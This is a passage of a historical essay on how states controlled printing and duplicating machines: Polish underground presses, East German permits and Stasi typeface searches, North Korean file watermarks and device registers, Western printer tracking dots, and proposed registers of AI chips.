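Paper was harder to find. The parish in the 1985 example above would have had to show documents to buy stencils, but a few dozen stencils fit in a coat pocket, while 2,000 copies of a four-page bulletin take 4,000 sheets, or eight reams. The state controlled paper mainly through its distribution, and the SB called paper the most sensitive point in the whole operation. To save paper, some periodicals shrank to half or even a quarter of their old page size.

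In the big cities, above all Warsaw, underground publishers offered employees of state and cooperative print rooms substantial sums to print for them. The print rooms had paper and ink, so the publishers did not have to find their own. The SB's analysts wrote that security in these places was ineffective and asked for new measures, twelve years after the censorship office had required every print room to keep an inventory and an order book. An employee who took a bribe would obviously have left the job out of the order book, and the missing paper could be detected only if someone counted the stock.

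### Seizures and gaps in police knowledge

The SB's headquarters and the Warsaw police put about 200 high-output machines out of action between 1982 and 1986, or about 40 a year. The national total was probably higher, because provincial police also made raids. After a raid, some papers switched from offset to screen printing, and others stopped for a time. But underground publishers replaced the machines, and in mid-1987 the SB judged that the publishers had rebuilt their printing base, though not to the level of 1983 to 1985.

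SB officers knew much more about people than about machines. They had open cases on 241 of the 411 periodicals, but they knew where the printing equipment was in only a few of those cases. They found distribution easier to investigate because distributors, unlike printers, had to approach readers. The share of periodicals under investigation also varied by city, with cases on 45 of 51 in Kraków but only 22 of 88 in Warsaw.

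The analysts blamed the gaps mainly on a shortage of good informers. Henryk Karkosza, who ran the Kraków publishing house Oficyna Literacka, informed for the SB from 1979 to 1989. The SB learned far more from informers like him than it could have from a list of registered duplicators. Most of its earlier investigations had also begun with an informer's report or a copy handed over by one.

### Why control failed in Poland

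Western supplies clearly mattered, especially for big print runs, because offset presses were hard to get in Poland. But they can't fully explain the underground press, since screen printing, the most common method in 1987, needed little from abroad. Leakage from state print rooms also helped, though the SB described it mostly as a problem in Warsaw and other large cities, and illegal periodicals appeared in every province.

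Mass support is probably the most important cause. Polish printers made thousands of copies of an issue with much the same equipment that produced 50 copies of an issue of *Ellenpontok* in Romania. They had couriers, spare apartments and readers who paid. *Books Are Weapons* estimates that the readership grew from thousands in the 1970s to millions in the 1980s and describes these readers as a national network that financed the opposition. Some printers earned 30,000 to 40,000 zlotys from the publishing houses, and distributors kept 10 to 25 per cent of what they sold. Publishers with this income could afford to lose a duplicator.

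Poland also had more experience of underground publishing than its neighbours. During the Second World War, the underground published about 1,500 books and a bulletin with a print run of 44,000. The Catholic Church kept some independence under communism, and Solidarity had given a large part of the working population practice in organising without the party.

The Polish government was also less harsh than Romania's, which sentenced Radu Filipescu to ten years for leaflets he printed in Bucharest. Poles who printed leaflets still took a real risk, because the government punished individual publishers, but according to Olaszek and Wołk it did not try to wipe out the movement completely. It declared an amnesty in July 1984 and released political prisoners again in September 1986.

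Changes in the number of periodicals provide a rough test of the register's effect. The number dropped from about 750 in the first half of 1984 to about 350 after the July amnesty. The re-registration of duplicators began in August, so the new rules could have contributed, but the SB credited the amnesty and its own operations. By June 1986, with the stricter register fully in force, the number had risen to about 490. It fell to 130 that November, after a wave of searches and the release of the prisoners, and recovered to 411 by the following June. Police raids and political events evidently had more influence than the registration rules.

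The register may still have worked on the people it was best suited to control, those who owned duplicators legally. A parish or an association with a legal machine had something to lose, and may well have refused to print a leaflet it would otherwise have printed. No one seems to have counted such refusals. There were also so many other presses that the leaflet could usually be printed elsewhere.

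Independent publishing surged again in the spring of 1989, according to the Hoover Institution, which holds more than 400 periodicals from 1989 and 1990. That June, Solidarity's candidates won nearly every parliamentary seat they could contest. Censorship formally ended in June 1990.

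## East Germany: printing permits, typeface searches and home computers

East Germany put more effort into licensing what people printed than into registering the machines they used. From 1959, wedding announcements, jam labels and political leaflets all needed a state permit, whatever equipment produced them. The police kept a register of commercial printing firms, but neither this register nor the permit rules required private individuals to register their typewriters. To find the author of an anonymous letter, the Stasi, the secret police, had to use samples it had gathered in other ways.

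### A permit for every print job

The permits went back to the Soviet occupation. *Gesetzblatt Nr. 26* (1951), an issue of the official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, contains guidelines for the permit offices that built on a Soviet military order of 1947. The *Anordnung über das Genehmigungsverfahren für die Herstellung von Druck- und Vervielfältigungserzeugnissen* (1959), an order of 20 July published in the same gazette, set the main rules for the following decades. It applied to all printed and duplicated matter, regardless of the number of copies or the kind of machine, device or object that made them. It also covered the type and plates for a job, and rubber stamps whose imprint counted as a duplicated text.

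The office that granted the permit depended on the item. The Ministry of Culture handled advent calendars and colouring books, the district councils picture postcards and lottery tickets, and the county councils letterheads, posters and family announcements. In the district and county councils, the department of internal affairs issued the permits, which suggests that the state saw even a postcard partly as a security matter.

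A small-town choir that wanted 200 programme booklets for a concert would have had to apply in writing to the county council, enclosing two copies of the complete text and pictures. According to the Gesetzblatt der DDR, officials could approve the booklet if its content fitted the law, the principles of "socialist construction" and the needs of cultural policy, and if they had enough paper left in their quota under the economic plan. An official who disliked the choir's programme could therefore refuse it by citing a paper shortage, without mentioning politics.

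The printer could start only after the permit arrived, and nobody could change the text without asking the council again. After the run, the printer wrote the number of copies under the permit stamp and signed the note. The choir had to make sure that the council received a copy of the booklet and that nobody reused the permit. The stamped manuscript stayed on file for at least two years. Every booklet carried the permit number and the printer's registration number so that, as in Poland, an inspector could trace it to the choir and the printing works.

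State offices, state-owned enterprises, the official parties and the mass organisations did not need permits for internal material they made on their own machines. This exemption was large because the state owned most of the economy. Licensed publishers did not need these permits for their books and newspapers either, but they worked under separate controls.

### The register of printing firms, and the fines

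East Germany did have one real register of equipment. An ordinance of 22 December 1950 required commercial printing and duplicating firms to register with the county police, submit an inventory and keep it up to date. Officers could enter the premises and check the work in progress. *Gesetzblatt Teil II Nr. 62* (1968) lists the revised penalties beside those for two other ordinances issued the same day as the printing ordinance. One required photographers to put a stamp and registration number on their pictures. The other barred owners of racing pigeons from using them to carry messages or cameras.

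The fines for unlicensed printing were low. The *Anpassungsverordnung* (1975), a set of revised penalties, provided for a reprimand or a fine of 10 to 300 marks for anyone who printed without a permit, left off the permit number or obstructed an inspection. Repeat offenders could be fined up to 1,000 marks. The regulation also let officials confiscate the equipment without compensation, even if it belonged to somebody else. A parish could therefore lose its duplicator if a group borrowed it and printed without a permit. The heads of the permit offices could impose these penalties themselves, without a trial.

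In their thesis, three Stasi officers, Lubas, Eschberger and Ludwig (1983), recommended the printing order and the 1950 ordinance as legal tools, along with rules on post, customs and public collections. A draft from about 1978, quoted in the Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi Records Archive, gives the Stasi's reasoning. The Stasi wanted to counter the Western charge that East Germany used criminal law against people with different opinions, and one way was to use measures outside criminal law. A fine for a missing permit number was such a measure, and it made the case look like a dispute about paperwork.

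The order seems to have lasted almost as long as East Germany itself. The Gesetzblatt der DDR (1990) includes the order's 1975 amendment in what was probably a list of repealed rules.

### Church papers for internal use

The 1959 order did not name churches among the exempt bodies. By the usual account, though, the authorities let parishes duplicate material for their own use without a permit, and the peace and environmental groups that met under church protection took advantage of this. These groups printed a line on the covers of their papers saying that they were only for use within the church.

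One example is an issue of Neue Weißenseer Blätter, from a church environmental group in East Berlin, which the Internet Archive put online in 2024. Its cover is marked "nur zur innerkirchlichen Information!" ("for information within the church only!"). It includes articles on military education for preschool children, the duplicating of information sheets and art thefts in Halle, which an official could easily have argued were not church business.

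The allowance survived mainly because the ruling party, the SED, wanted peace with the churches. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the party tried from 1978 to respect an informal truce with church leaders, and open police action on church premises was unusual in the 1970s and 1980s. Unlike a private owner of a duplicator, a parish had a large institution that could complain on its behalf. Much of what opposition groups produced depended on parish rooms and machines. The Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft, which runs an archive of the East German opposition, has been collecting the country's samizdat since 1992, and its catalogue is more than 200 pages long.

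This kind of tolerance was also easy to withdraw. The 1959 order gave no one a right to it, and a paper with neither the church marking nor a permit was plainly illegal.

### Searching for authors by type and handwriting

Anonymous writers did not apply for printing permits, so the Stasi had to trace them. It called this work *Schriftenfahndung*, roughly "searching by script", whether the texts were typed or handwritten. At least three parts of the organisation were involved.

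| Part of the Stasi | Role in the search | Samples and aids it held |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department M (mail control) | Picked suspicious letters out of the post | Copied letters and rules for classifying handwriting |
| Main Department XX and its district offices (opposition, churches, culture) | Looked for the author | Anonymous letters, comparison handwriting, a picture catalogue of typewriters |
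| Line IX (criminal investigation) | Questioned suspects and took samples | Handwriting of the people it investigated |

The search often began in the post. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, full-time Stasi staff in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms at the 15 sorting offices. They filtered all letters against set criteria and looked more closely at foreign mail and at letters to or from East Berlin and the district capitals. The Stasi-Mediathek also explains that if the Stasi could not connect a leaflet or letter with anyone, it opened a case "against unknown" and looked into people who might have written it.

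An examiner could work out the likely make of typewriter from a typed page. To help find the machine itself, the Stasi's Leipzig office had an illustrated catalogue, which survives in the Bundesarchiv as *Schreibmaschinen-Bilderkatalog als Hilfsmittel für die Fahndung nach Schreibmaschinen* (1984). With the pictures, an officer or informer who knew nothing about type could presumably recognise the right model on a colleague's desk. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Schulungsmaterial für die Schriftenfahndung*, the office also trained its staff with papers from an old case, code-named "Schacht", including a search table and examples of several people's typing and handwriting.

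Stasi officers noted typewriters when they secretly searched people's homes. The Stasi-Mediathek has their report on the flat of a man code-named "Revisor", who had asked a West German journalist to help him find a publisher. In a wardrobe in the corridor they found an Optima "Elite" typewriter and five volumes of poetry. While inside, they could also have typed a page on it to take with them. The Stasi later made a training film about the case.

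The Stasi had dedicated handwriting collections. Its Magdeburg office kept a "script store" of anonymous letters and comparison material. One part of that store, the Bundesarchiv's *Schriftenvergleichsmaterial von männlichen Personen*, holds men's handwriting from 1959 to 1978. Department M's files include the Bundesarchiv's *Kopien von Briefen aus der Postkontrolle und Klassifizierungsalgorithmen zur lateinischen Schreibschrift*. The "algorithms" in the title were procedures for sorting handwriting into classes.

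Zank, Knoblauch and colleagues (1981), a Stasi thesis, explains how interrogators obtained samples. Interrogators could not force suspects to write in a usable way, so they had to persuade them. They also had to make sure experts could compare the sample with both the text under investigation and texts the Stasi might receive later. Under a 1971 instruction, samples from everyone Line IX investigated went into the comparison collections, as did samples from people investigated by one branch of the ordinary criminal police.

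The Stasi's handwriting collections grew mainly from people who had already come to its attention. This is the biggest difference from Romania, where the 1983 rules required a typed sheet from every office typewriter, whoever used it. The Stasi's collections were useful against someone who wrote a second letter after an earlier investigation, but much less useful against a careful person with no record. The Stasi may also have collected type samples from some workplaces, but East Germany does not appear to have had a general file of typewriter owners.

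### How many authors the Stasi found

There is no good figure for how many cases the Stasi solved through type or handwriting. According to a draft speech by its minister, Erich Mielke (1972), the clear-up rate for "anti-state agitation" was still too low to speak of real progress. Mielke may have exaggerated to get more effort from his staff, but he is unlikely to have chosen those words if the method usually worked.

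The number of prosecutions is a poor substitute for a count of anonymous authors. According to an annual report by the Ministry for State Security (MfS), writing accounted for more than 60 per cent of agitation cases in 1969. The MfS recorded 111 proceedings for agitation and defamation of the state combined in 1975, and 232 in 1976. Those totals include spoken remarks and signed letters, so the number of anonymous authors among them must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

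Many writers did not try to hide who they were. The Stasi-Mediathek reports that between September and December 1988 the authorities detained and opened proceedings against 55 people, 17 of them in the Dresden area, over hostile letters to state bodies. They were protesting because officials had turned down their applications to leave the country. Most of them probably signed their letters, since someone who wants an official to reverse a decision has to give their name.

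Main Department XX drew up a nationwide list of hostile writings every month. The list for January 1989 includes a case in Leipzig, where opposition groups used wax stencils and spirit duplicators to make about 1,900 copies of an appeal for a silent march, the Stasi-Mediathek reports. Officers caught two people handing them out, made further arrests, and opened proceedings with detention against 11 people in all, but almost 200 people still marched. As with Radu Filipescu in Romania, the police identified their first suspects by catching someone with the leaflets.

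The failure involved a letter-writer in the Potsdam district who had been sending letters and postcards to local party offices since September 1987. They called the officials of the small town of Gransee "corrupt majesties", and one came with a newspaper photograph of an official altered to look like a devil. The return address was "Hans Fegefeuer, Satansweg", or Hans Purgatory, Satan's Way. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi had opened a case called "Impressionist" but still had not identified the author after 16 months. The same list has six cases of authors who had written before or had written more than once that month.

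The search for one author could take years. The Bundesarchiv's *Schriftenfahndung zum Operativen Vorgang "Birke"* covers a Magdeburg case that ran from 1972 to 1976 and involved forensic examiners and graphologists. By the autumn of 1989, Main Department XX and its district offices had almost 1,500 full-time employees, and the main department alone had slightly more than 1,500 informers. They had many other duties, but an organisation of that size had enough people to carry out such slow searches.

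### The raid on the Environmental Library

The Environmental Library was a reading room and meeting place in the parish house of the Zion Church in East Berlin. Its members printed the *Umweltblätter*, an environmental paper with the church marking, on duplicators in the cellar. In the autumn of 1987 they also agreed to print *Grenzfall*, a periodical by a human rights group that worked outside the church. *Grenzfall* lacked the protection of the church marking, and the Stasi planned to catch the printers in the act.

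By the usual account, Stasi officers and a prosecutor entered the library's rooms on the night of 24 to 25 November 1987, planning to catch people printing *Grenzfall*. That work had not begun, and the people there were printing the *Umweltblätter*. The officers still seized the duplicators, stencils and papers and detained everyone present, including a 14-year-old boy. They soon released most of the detainees but held two of the library's main figures, Wolfgang Rüddenklau and Bert Schlegel.

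Supporters began a candlelight vigil at the Zion Church. Western television, which much of East Germany could watch, reported it, and groups in other towns held protests. The authorities released the last two prisoners on 28 November, after about three days. The library continued to operate, and the raid made it far better known than *Grenzfall* could have.

The state had the legal power to act against *Grenzfall*, which had no permit. Under the order of 1959, officials could have fined its printers and confiscated the machines. The raid went wrong because the officers found a different paper, and because entering church rooms at night broke the state's truce with the churches. The Stasi-Mediathek reports that after these releases, and others following protests in January 1988, even SED members doubted whether the Stasi could still act effectively against its opponents. The Stasi went on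 jailing less prominent people until the autumn of 1989.

### Home computers, printers and disks

Home computers reached East Germany late and in small numbers. Suess writes in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook on the Stasi, that the Soviet bloc had missed the microelectronic revolution. He blames bad economic priorities, the general weakness of the system and a kind of double embargo, in which the Soviet military kept its technology from civilian industry while the West restricted exports.

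By the usual account, most East German small computers, such as the KC 85, went to schools, clubs and workplaces. Many private users had a Commodore or an Atari that relatives had brought from the West, or bought one second-hand for several thousand marks. From 1986, a computer club at the House of Young Talents, a youth centre in East Berlin, let young people use Western machines and swap programs. Press accounts based on Stasi files describe informers in the computer scene and a list of games officers considered objectionable, including *Raid over Moscow*. The state thus tolerated and partly funded the hobby, while the Stasi watched the people who took part.

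Private owners do not seem to have ever had to register their computers. The 1950 ordinance applied only to commercial firms, so it did not cover a teenager with a Commodore. Customs officers may have recorded some machines at the border, and Stasi files on clubs could have included some owners' names, but neither would have listed all owners.

Printers, however, fell under the order of 1959, which applied to any equipment that duplicated text. An environmental group that printed 50 copies of a newsletter on a dot-matrix printer needed a permit, just as it would have with a stencil duplicator. The government did not have to amend the order when a new kind of machine appeared, whereas a register of typewriters would not have covered printers. Searching by typeface would have become harder with dot-matrix printers. They build each letter from a pattern of pins, so two printers of the same model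 produce nearly identical pages unless a pin is damaged.

The order was less clear about disks. It covered type, plates and similar items from which people printed, and an official might have argued that this included a disk with a newsletter on it. A more natural reading is that the text needed a permit only when someone printed it, which is close to the Soviet practice of sealing printers and ignoring computers. One side of a Commodore disk held about 170,000 characters, or roughly 85 typed pages, and a friend could copy it in a few minutes without using any paper. The customs and postal rules that Lubas and colleagues listed might have stopped such a disk at the border, but an inspector would have needed a compatible computer to read it.

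## Devices that mark their own output: North Korean computers and Western printers

When East German computer owners swapped disks, the files carried no trace of the machines they had been on. North Korea's Red Star operating system writes the serial number of the computer's hard disk into documents and pictures that pass through the machine. Many colour laser printers sold in the West similarly mark paper with a number, encoded in almost invisible yellow dots. In both cases, the police still need to link the number to a person. North Korea makes owners register their devices. Western police have no general register of printer owners, so they depend on manufacturers, sellers and employers.

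### Registers and licences in North Korea

Under a law revised in 2023, anyone in North Korea who buys a computer or a mobile phone has ten days to register it. The 2015 version covered only radio equipment, such as radios and televisions. 38 North's *North Korea’s Revised Radio Wave Control Law* (2025) describes the revised rules, using a copy of the law that came loaded on a North Korean smartphone. The Radio Wave Supervision Agency must also inspect each device, and it issues separate certificates for inspection and registration. Owners must register even a device that has passed inspection and can't receive anything foreign, evidently because the government wants to know who owns the approved machines too.

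The certificates are probably the small stickers that appear on many North Korean electronics. *Project Reveal*, a study of the country's digital controls by Williams and Schiess, describes two on an Achim tablet. The first, dated 19 July 2018, came from a room of the Publication Censorship Bureau, which had apparently approved the software. The radio supervisors added the second on 27 August, apparently for the hardware. Both stickers carried numbers for the tablet. According to 38 North, some stickers also act as seals that break if anyone opens the case.

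Individuals who break the basic rules face fines of 100,000 to 1 million won. For comparison, a Pyongyang store seems to have priced a 43-inch television at 264,000 won in 2020. In serious cases, offenders can be sentenced to up to three months of unpaid labour or a term in a labour camp.

Group 109, a unit that hunts for foreign media, does much of the checking. Williams and Slavney (2024), in *Digital Surveillance in North Korea*, place it under the Ministry of State Security and write that its agents often stop people in the street to look at their phones. According to the Korea Times (2025), 175 escapees told the UN human rights office that between late 2022 and late 2024 the unit tapped phones and other devices, searched homes without warrants, and confiscated radios, USB drives and unauthorised publications. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; North Korea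 2025* reports that house-to-house searches without warrants continued. People who are caught can often bribe their way out of serious punishment, so the fines in the law are a poor guide to what offenders pay.

North Korea registers and inspects computers, but printers also require a licence. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea cracks down on printers to stop anti-state publishing* (2021) quotes a resident of North Hamgyong province who said that a buyer had to apply to the police, the state security department and the publishing guidance bureau. The buyer then had to register the printer and get an operator's licence before printing anything. Only one state trading company could import printers and sell them to the public, while many firms sold computers to anyone with the money. Another resident said that inspectors confiscated every printer that was unregistered or whose serial number didn't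 match its papers.

Both residents were anonymous, but their account is consistent with an older one. In *NK shuts down residents' computer printers*, Lee (2011) relayed a report that the authorities had shut down private printers because people were printing and passing around officials' confidential documents. Soviet First Departments had the same priorities when they sealed the printers over holidays and ignored the computers.

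North Koreans have also needed permission for phones. An escapee who reached South Korea in 2017 told Williams and Schiess that he had needed stamps from the local police and the security agency, and that approval took about three months. The process may have become faster since.

The newest register covers DVD players. Daily NK (2026) reports that state repair centres in the mining city of Tanchon began registering the owners of one domestic model. Owners had to bring the player and a state identity card, and each player could have only one registered user. Unregistered players would stop playing videos. According to the newspaper's source, people became reluctant to lend their players or insert someone else's disc because the device was now tied to their name. Romania, by contrast, apparently needed an explicit ban to stop people from lending typewriters. The report relies on one anonymous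 source in one city, however, and the effect on lending is hard to check from outside the country.

### How Red Star marks a file

Red Star is a version of the free operating system Linux that a state computing centre adapted to look like Apple's. Version 3.0 leaked online in December 2014. In July 2015 Insinuator (2015), the blog of a German security company, compared a Word file before and after it was moved to a Red Star computer and found 32 extra bytes near the beginning. That December two of the company's analysts, Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess, explained the mechanism at a hackers' conference.

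When the computer starts, a background program reads the hard disk's serial number. It puts the letters "WM", probably for "watermark", in front of the number and encrypts the result with a key shared by every copy of Red Star. When the user plugs in a USB stick or opens a document, the program writes the encrypted number into the file and adds the letters "EOF" so it can find the mark later. The mark goes after the end of the image data in a JPEG, where viewing programs ignore it, and into empty space near the start of a Word document.

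Schiess demonstrated this with a letter on a USB stick. Plugging in the stick should have marked the letter, but the program is buggy and nothing happened. Schiess then opened the letter in the word processor and closed it without editing it, which was enough to mark the file. The two analysts confirmed the marking for Word documents, JPEG and PNG pictures and AVI videos. Red Star did not mark applications, which suggests that its makers cared about files that carry information.

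If the file goes to another Red Star computer, that computer adds its own mark after the first. Suppose a photograph starts on computer A and goes to B, whose owner gives copies to C and D. The copy on C then carries the serial numbers of A, B and C, and the copy on D those of A, B and D. An investigator who seized both copies could see that each had gone from A to B, and that B's owner had handed out the photograph at least twice. With enough copies, the investigator could trace how the file spread and see who had passed on the most copies.

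The tree would contain errors. If B ran Windows, or if the marking failed there, the copy on C would show only A and C, and A's owner would seem to have given the photograph directly to C's owner, a stranger. The first mark identifies the first Red Star computer that marked the file, not the author, who may be a photographer in Seoul. Because every copy of Red Star contains the key, anyone who extracts it can also write a false mark with somebody else's serial number. The marks are therefore useful for finding people to question but would be weak evidence in a court that required proof.

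The marks are very hard to avoid for someone who has only a Red Star computer. The marking program protects itself so that even an administrator can't stop it directly, and editing certain system files makes the computer restart, sometimes repeatedly. A user would have to disable several programs that protect one another, in the right order. But someone with any other computer can easily cut the extra bytes off the end of a picture. *Exploring North Korea’s Surveillance Technology* (Grunow and Schiess, 2017) calls the technique unsophisticated for this reason and notes that it does not stop a file from spreading.

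A serial number also has to be linked to a person. Schiess suggested that the software might send each computer's disk number to a government server, but neither analyst saw it do so, even when they left a Red Star computer running for two days. The device register could provide that link only if it lists the hard disk's serial number, which differs from the one on the outside of the case. Descriptions of the 2023 law don't make clear whether it does. Without such a link, an inspector would have to visit suspects and check their disks.

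### What researchers have learned since 2015

The marks are part of a wider system. In *Project Reveal*, Williams and Schiess examined official software that prepares media files for phones. One of the programs, Pigeon, can recognise a Red Star mark, so its developers clearly expected to receive files from Red Star computers.

Red Star may also be spreading. Hong and Kang (2025), citing a party member in North Hamgyong, report that party and government offices were replacing Chinese computers with domestic ones because of viruses and leaks of classified information. 38 North's *Three things to read, from August 2025* (2025) adds that the programme began in mid-May and that the new computers run software based on Red Star. That implies many offices had been using something else, so only some of the country's computers had been adding the marks. Nobody outside North Korea seems to have checked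 whether the new software still adds them.

On tablets and phones, the government moved from tracing files to blocking them. Insinuator's *Woolim* (2016) describes a tablet that does this with digital signatures. The government signs files with a secret key, and each device has a matching public key that can check the signature but can't create one. When someone tries to open a file, the tablet checks for one of two signatures. NATISIGN shows that the government approved the file, and SELFSIGN shows that the device itself made it, for example with its camera. If a file has neither, the tablet's standard apps refuse to open it, and later phones delete it.

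The SELFSIGN signature also identifies the device that created a file, because it contains the device's number (IMEI) and the SIM card's number (IMSI) in encrypted form. A photograph taken on the tablet can therefore be tied to that tablet, and another tablet of the same model can't open it. Officials can let chosen phones open a file by using programs such as Pigeon to add the phones' numbers to its signature. The resulting list shows which phones may open the file, whereas the list that Red Star adds shows where a file has been.

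Two escapees told Williams and Schiess that students and programmers had got around the signatures by loading Chinese software through the USB port, which gave them full control of their phones. One guessed that fewer than 10 per cent of people had tried this, and the other estimated about 30 per cent of the university students he knew. The port no longer accepted the software on phones from about 2017 or 2018, and a 2020 law made installing it a crime.

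38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026) finds that the signature system was still in use in March 2026, when at least 24 domestic phone brands were on sale. The phones also have an app called Trace Viewer that takes screenshots during use. Owners can see when it took each one but can't view or delete them. 38 North thinks the app is meant to make people more cautious, which it can do even if no official looks at the screenshots.

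The most important change for tracing is in an app that identifies phone users. Daily NK obtained two versions and found that the app links each user's personal data, phone number code and SIM card to a permanent ten-digit number, which people need for services such as the Samhung electronic wallet. If officials can decrypt the device number in a photograph's signature, they can look up the owner in the same records. To trace a leaflet this way, Romania's militia would have needed the list of typewriters and the type samples from every office. However, there is no public case of police catching a North Korean this way, and *Project Reveal* found no evidence at the time that the authorities were exploiting phone data on a large scale. Williams and Slavney note that the state still relies heavily on informers, and cite others' estimates that up to one person in 20 belongs to the surveillance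 system.

### Yellow dots on colour printouts

*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mostly on documents from the US Federal Reserve and the European Union, traces the marks on Western printouts to the early 1990s, when European central banks feared that cheap colour copiers would let anyone forge banknotes. The manufacturers, nearly all of them Japanese, feared that governments would restrict their machines. Their trade association offered a voluntary arrangement under which each company would make its copiers and printers add a hidden code to every page. The system seems to have started in 1993.

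To trace a forged note, a police officer scanned it on an ordinary computer using BITMAP, a program supplied on floppy disk. The program identified the manufacturer. The officer then contacted a designated person at that company, who looked up the specific machine at no charge. By 1998 the disks were going to 23 countries. The central banks' working group kept track of companies that were slow to answer.

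The public knew little about what the code contained until 2005, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, decoded it for one line of Xerox printers. The dots gave the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. Seth Schoen, who worked on the project, told Tom's Hardware that the team had expected a serial number but not a time accurate to the minute (*Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*).

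The team collected test pages from supporters and studied the yellow dots under blue light, which makes them look black. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows that the printer repeats all over the page. The lower seven rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the values of the dots in each column. Serial number 00654321 becomes four columns with the values 00, 65, 43 and 21. The printer encodes 65 with dots in the 64 and 1 rows.

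The top row is for detecting errors. Every column must have an odd number of dots, so the printer adds a top dot to the column for 65, which has two, but not to the column for 21, which has three. The first column does the same for the rows. If a speck of dirt looks like a dot, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the error is where they cross.

For the police, the code is far better than a type sample because it doesn't change as the machine wears, differs for every machine and needs no page for comparison. Its main weakness is that it needs yellow toner, so someone who knows about the dots can avoid them by using a black-and-white laser printer.

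The dots have also become easier to detect. In 2018 computer scientists in Dresden released DEDA, a free program that finds the dots in a scan, decodes several manufacturers' patterns and can add extra dots to a page to hide the real ones. A journalist can now check a leaked document for dots before publishing it, which in 2005 required a microscope.

### What identified Reality Winner

The dots became widely known in June 2017 through the case of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who had sent a secret report to the news site The Intercept. Soon after the site published scans of the report on 5 June, Robert Graham, a security expert, found yellow dots in them. Sun Journal repeated his explanation of how such dots show when and where someone printed a document. The Washington Times (2017) wrote that experts thought the published document contained enough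 information to narrow down the source.

By then Winner had already admitted printing the report, when FBI agents questioned her at her home on Saturday 3 June, two days before the scans appeared. The investigators had worked from a copy that The Intercept had shown the government to check whether it was real. According to the FBI's affidavit, as described in Government Executive (2017), the pages looked creased, which suggested that somebody had printed them and carried them out by hand. The NSA found from its records that six people had printed the report, then checked their desk computers and found that Winner had been in email contact with the news site. The audit found no such contact for the other five, according to the affidavit passage in Poynter (2017).

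The evidence in the affidavit was therefore the print records, the emails and the confession. Fortune (2017) also called the traces on her work computers a far bigger giveaway than the dots. Investigators may have read the dots on their own copy, but they hardly needed to, since only six people had printed the report. The dots would have mattered more if 600 people had printed it, because the serial number and time they encode would have pointed to one print job in the log.

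### From a number to a name

| | Red Star computer | North Korean phone | Western colour laser printer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the mark | Hard disk serial | Phone and SIM card | Printer serial, often with the time |
| Who can link it to a person | An inspector who checks the disk, or the register if it lists disks | The state, through the user's ten-digit number | A manufacturer or seller with a record of the customer, or an employer with print logs |
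| How officials get the link | Inspections and searches without warrants | State records and street checks | A request to the company, or a court order |
| Permission to own the device | No, but registration within ten days | Yes, at least until 2017 | No |

A Western printer's serial number is harder to trace to a person. An office that leases a copier has a contract and a service record, so the manufacturer can probably name the customer. Someone who paid cash for a home printer may appear in no record, and the number could then be traced only as far as the shop. Even a complete record would name only the buyer, and an office printer may have fifty users. In the Winner case, the agency could name individuals because, as an employer, it logged print jobs on its own machines.

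Legal protection was weaker than the table may suggest. *Tracking dots in printers* reports that in the 1990s manufacturers simply answered police requests, and that legislatures never debated the arrangement. A company could have refused and made the police go to court, but the working group was pressing companies to answer faster. The main safeguards came later, when prosecutors had to show a judge their evidence and a defendant could dispute it.

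The use of the dots also widened. In 2003 EU governments agreed to fund a central database at Europol, the EU police agency, that was to include personal data on people and companies connected with traced printers. By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about other documents than about forged euros. This is function creep, the use of records beyond their original purpose, and it happened in democracies with courts and a free press. The database was still much narrower than a register of owners, because it listed a printer only after that printer had come up in an investigation.

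Because the dots were secret, they affected ordinary users differently. A North Korean who sees Trace Viewer on the screen or a sticker on the case knows that the state is interested in the machine, and may self-censor. Most people who owned a colour printer in 1995 didn't know it marked their pages, so the dots could help catch a forger but couldn't discourage them from printing leaflets. Since 2005 the dots may have discouraged some people, though a cautious person can use a black-and-white printer instead.

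The largest practical difference is that a North Korean owner needs official permission to replace a printer. Radio Free Asia's source in North Hamgyong said that when a photo studio's printer broke, the owner would sometimes secretly buy the same model and use it under the old printer's papers. Inspectors compared the serial numbers and took the replacement, which had cost 500 to 600 dollars, and the studio could no longer print photographs. A studio owner in Ohio could buy a new printer the same afternoon without official approval, though it might print its serial number in yellow dots on its pages.

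## What registers of AI chips would record

AI chips have serial numbers, as do the printers that mark their pages with yellow dots. Recent data-centre chips also contain a secret key that can prove their identity over a network. But as of early December 2026, no country appears to have a general register of who owns these chips and where they are. The US Congress is considering a bill to check the location of chips sold abroad. The most detailed plan for a full register is a draft treaty from 2025, which no government has adopted.

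### Sampling chips to catch a forbidden training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early design for inspecting AI chips. It was meant to let governments check that nobody had used large numbers of chips to train a model in breach of agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that each snapshot matched a transcript.

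Of the records in these proposals, the snapshot is most like a type sample, but inspectors would already know which chip it came from and would use it to learn what the owner did with the chip.

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and has used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each chip that inspectors pick has a 90 per cent chance of holding no trace of the run, so a sample of 30 would miss it about 4 per cent of the time, and a sample of 44 less than 1 per cent. If a share p of the chips took part, n picks miss the run with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Sampling works only if the list is complete. If the company had left those 1,000 chips off, inspectors could check all the others and find nothing, which is why Shavit also wanted governments to track chips through the supply chain.

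The design left out personal computers, because Shavit considered it ethically unacceptable to police what individuals did on them. At first, it would also not fully cover the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that companies had already sold, since many lacked the necessary security features and governments might not be able to find them.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, described an international chip registry to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The paper conceded that such controls could expose private and commercial information and strengthen those already powerful. It recommended excluding non-AI hardware and small amounts of compute, and regularly reviewing the list of covered chips.

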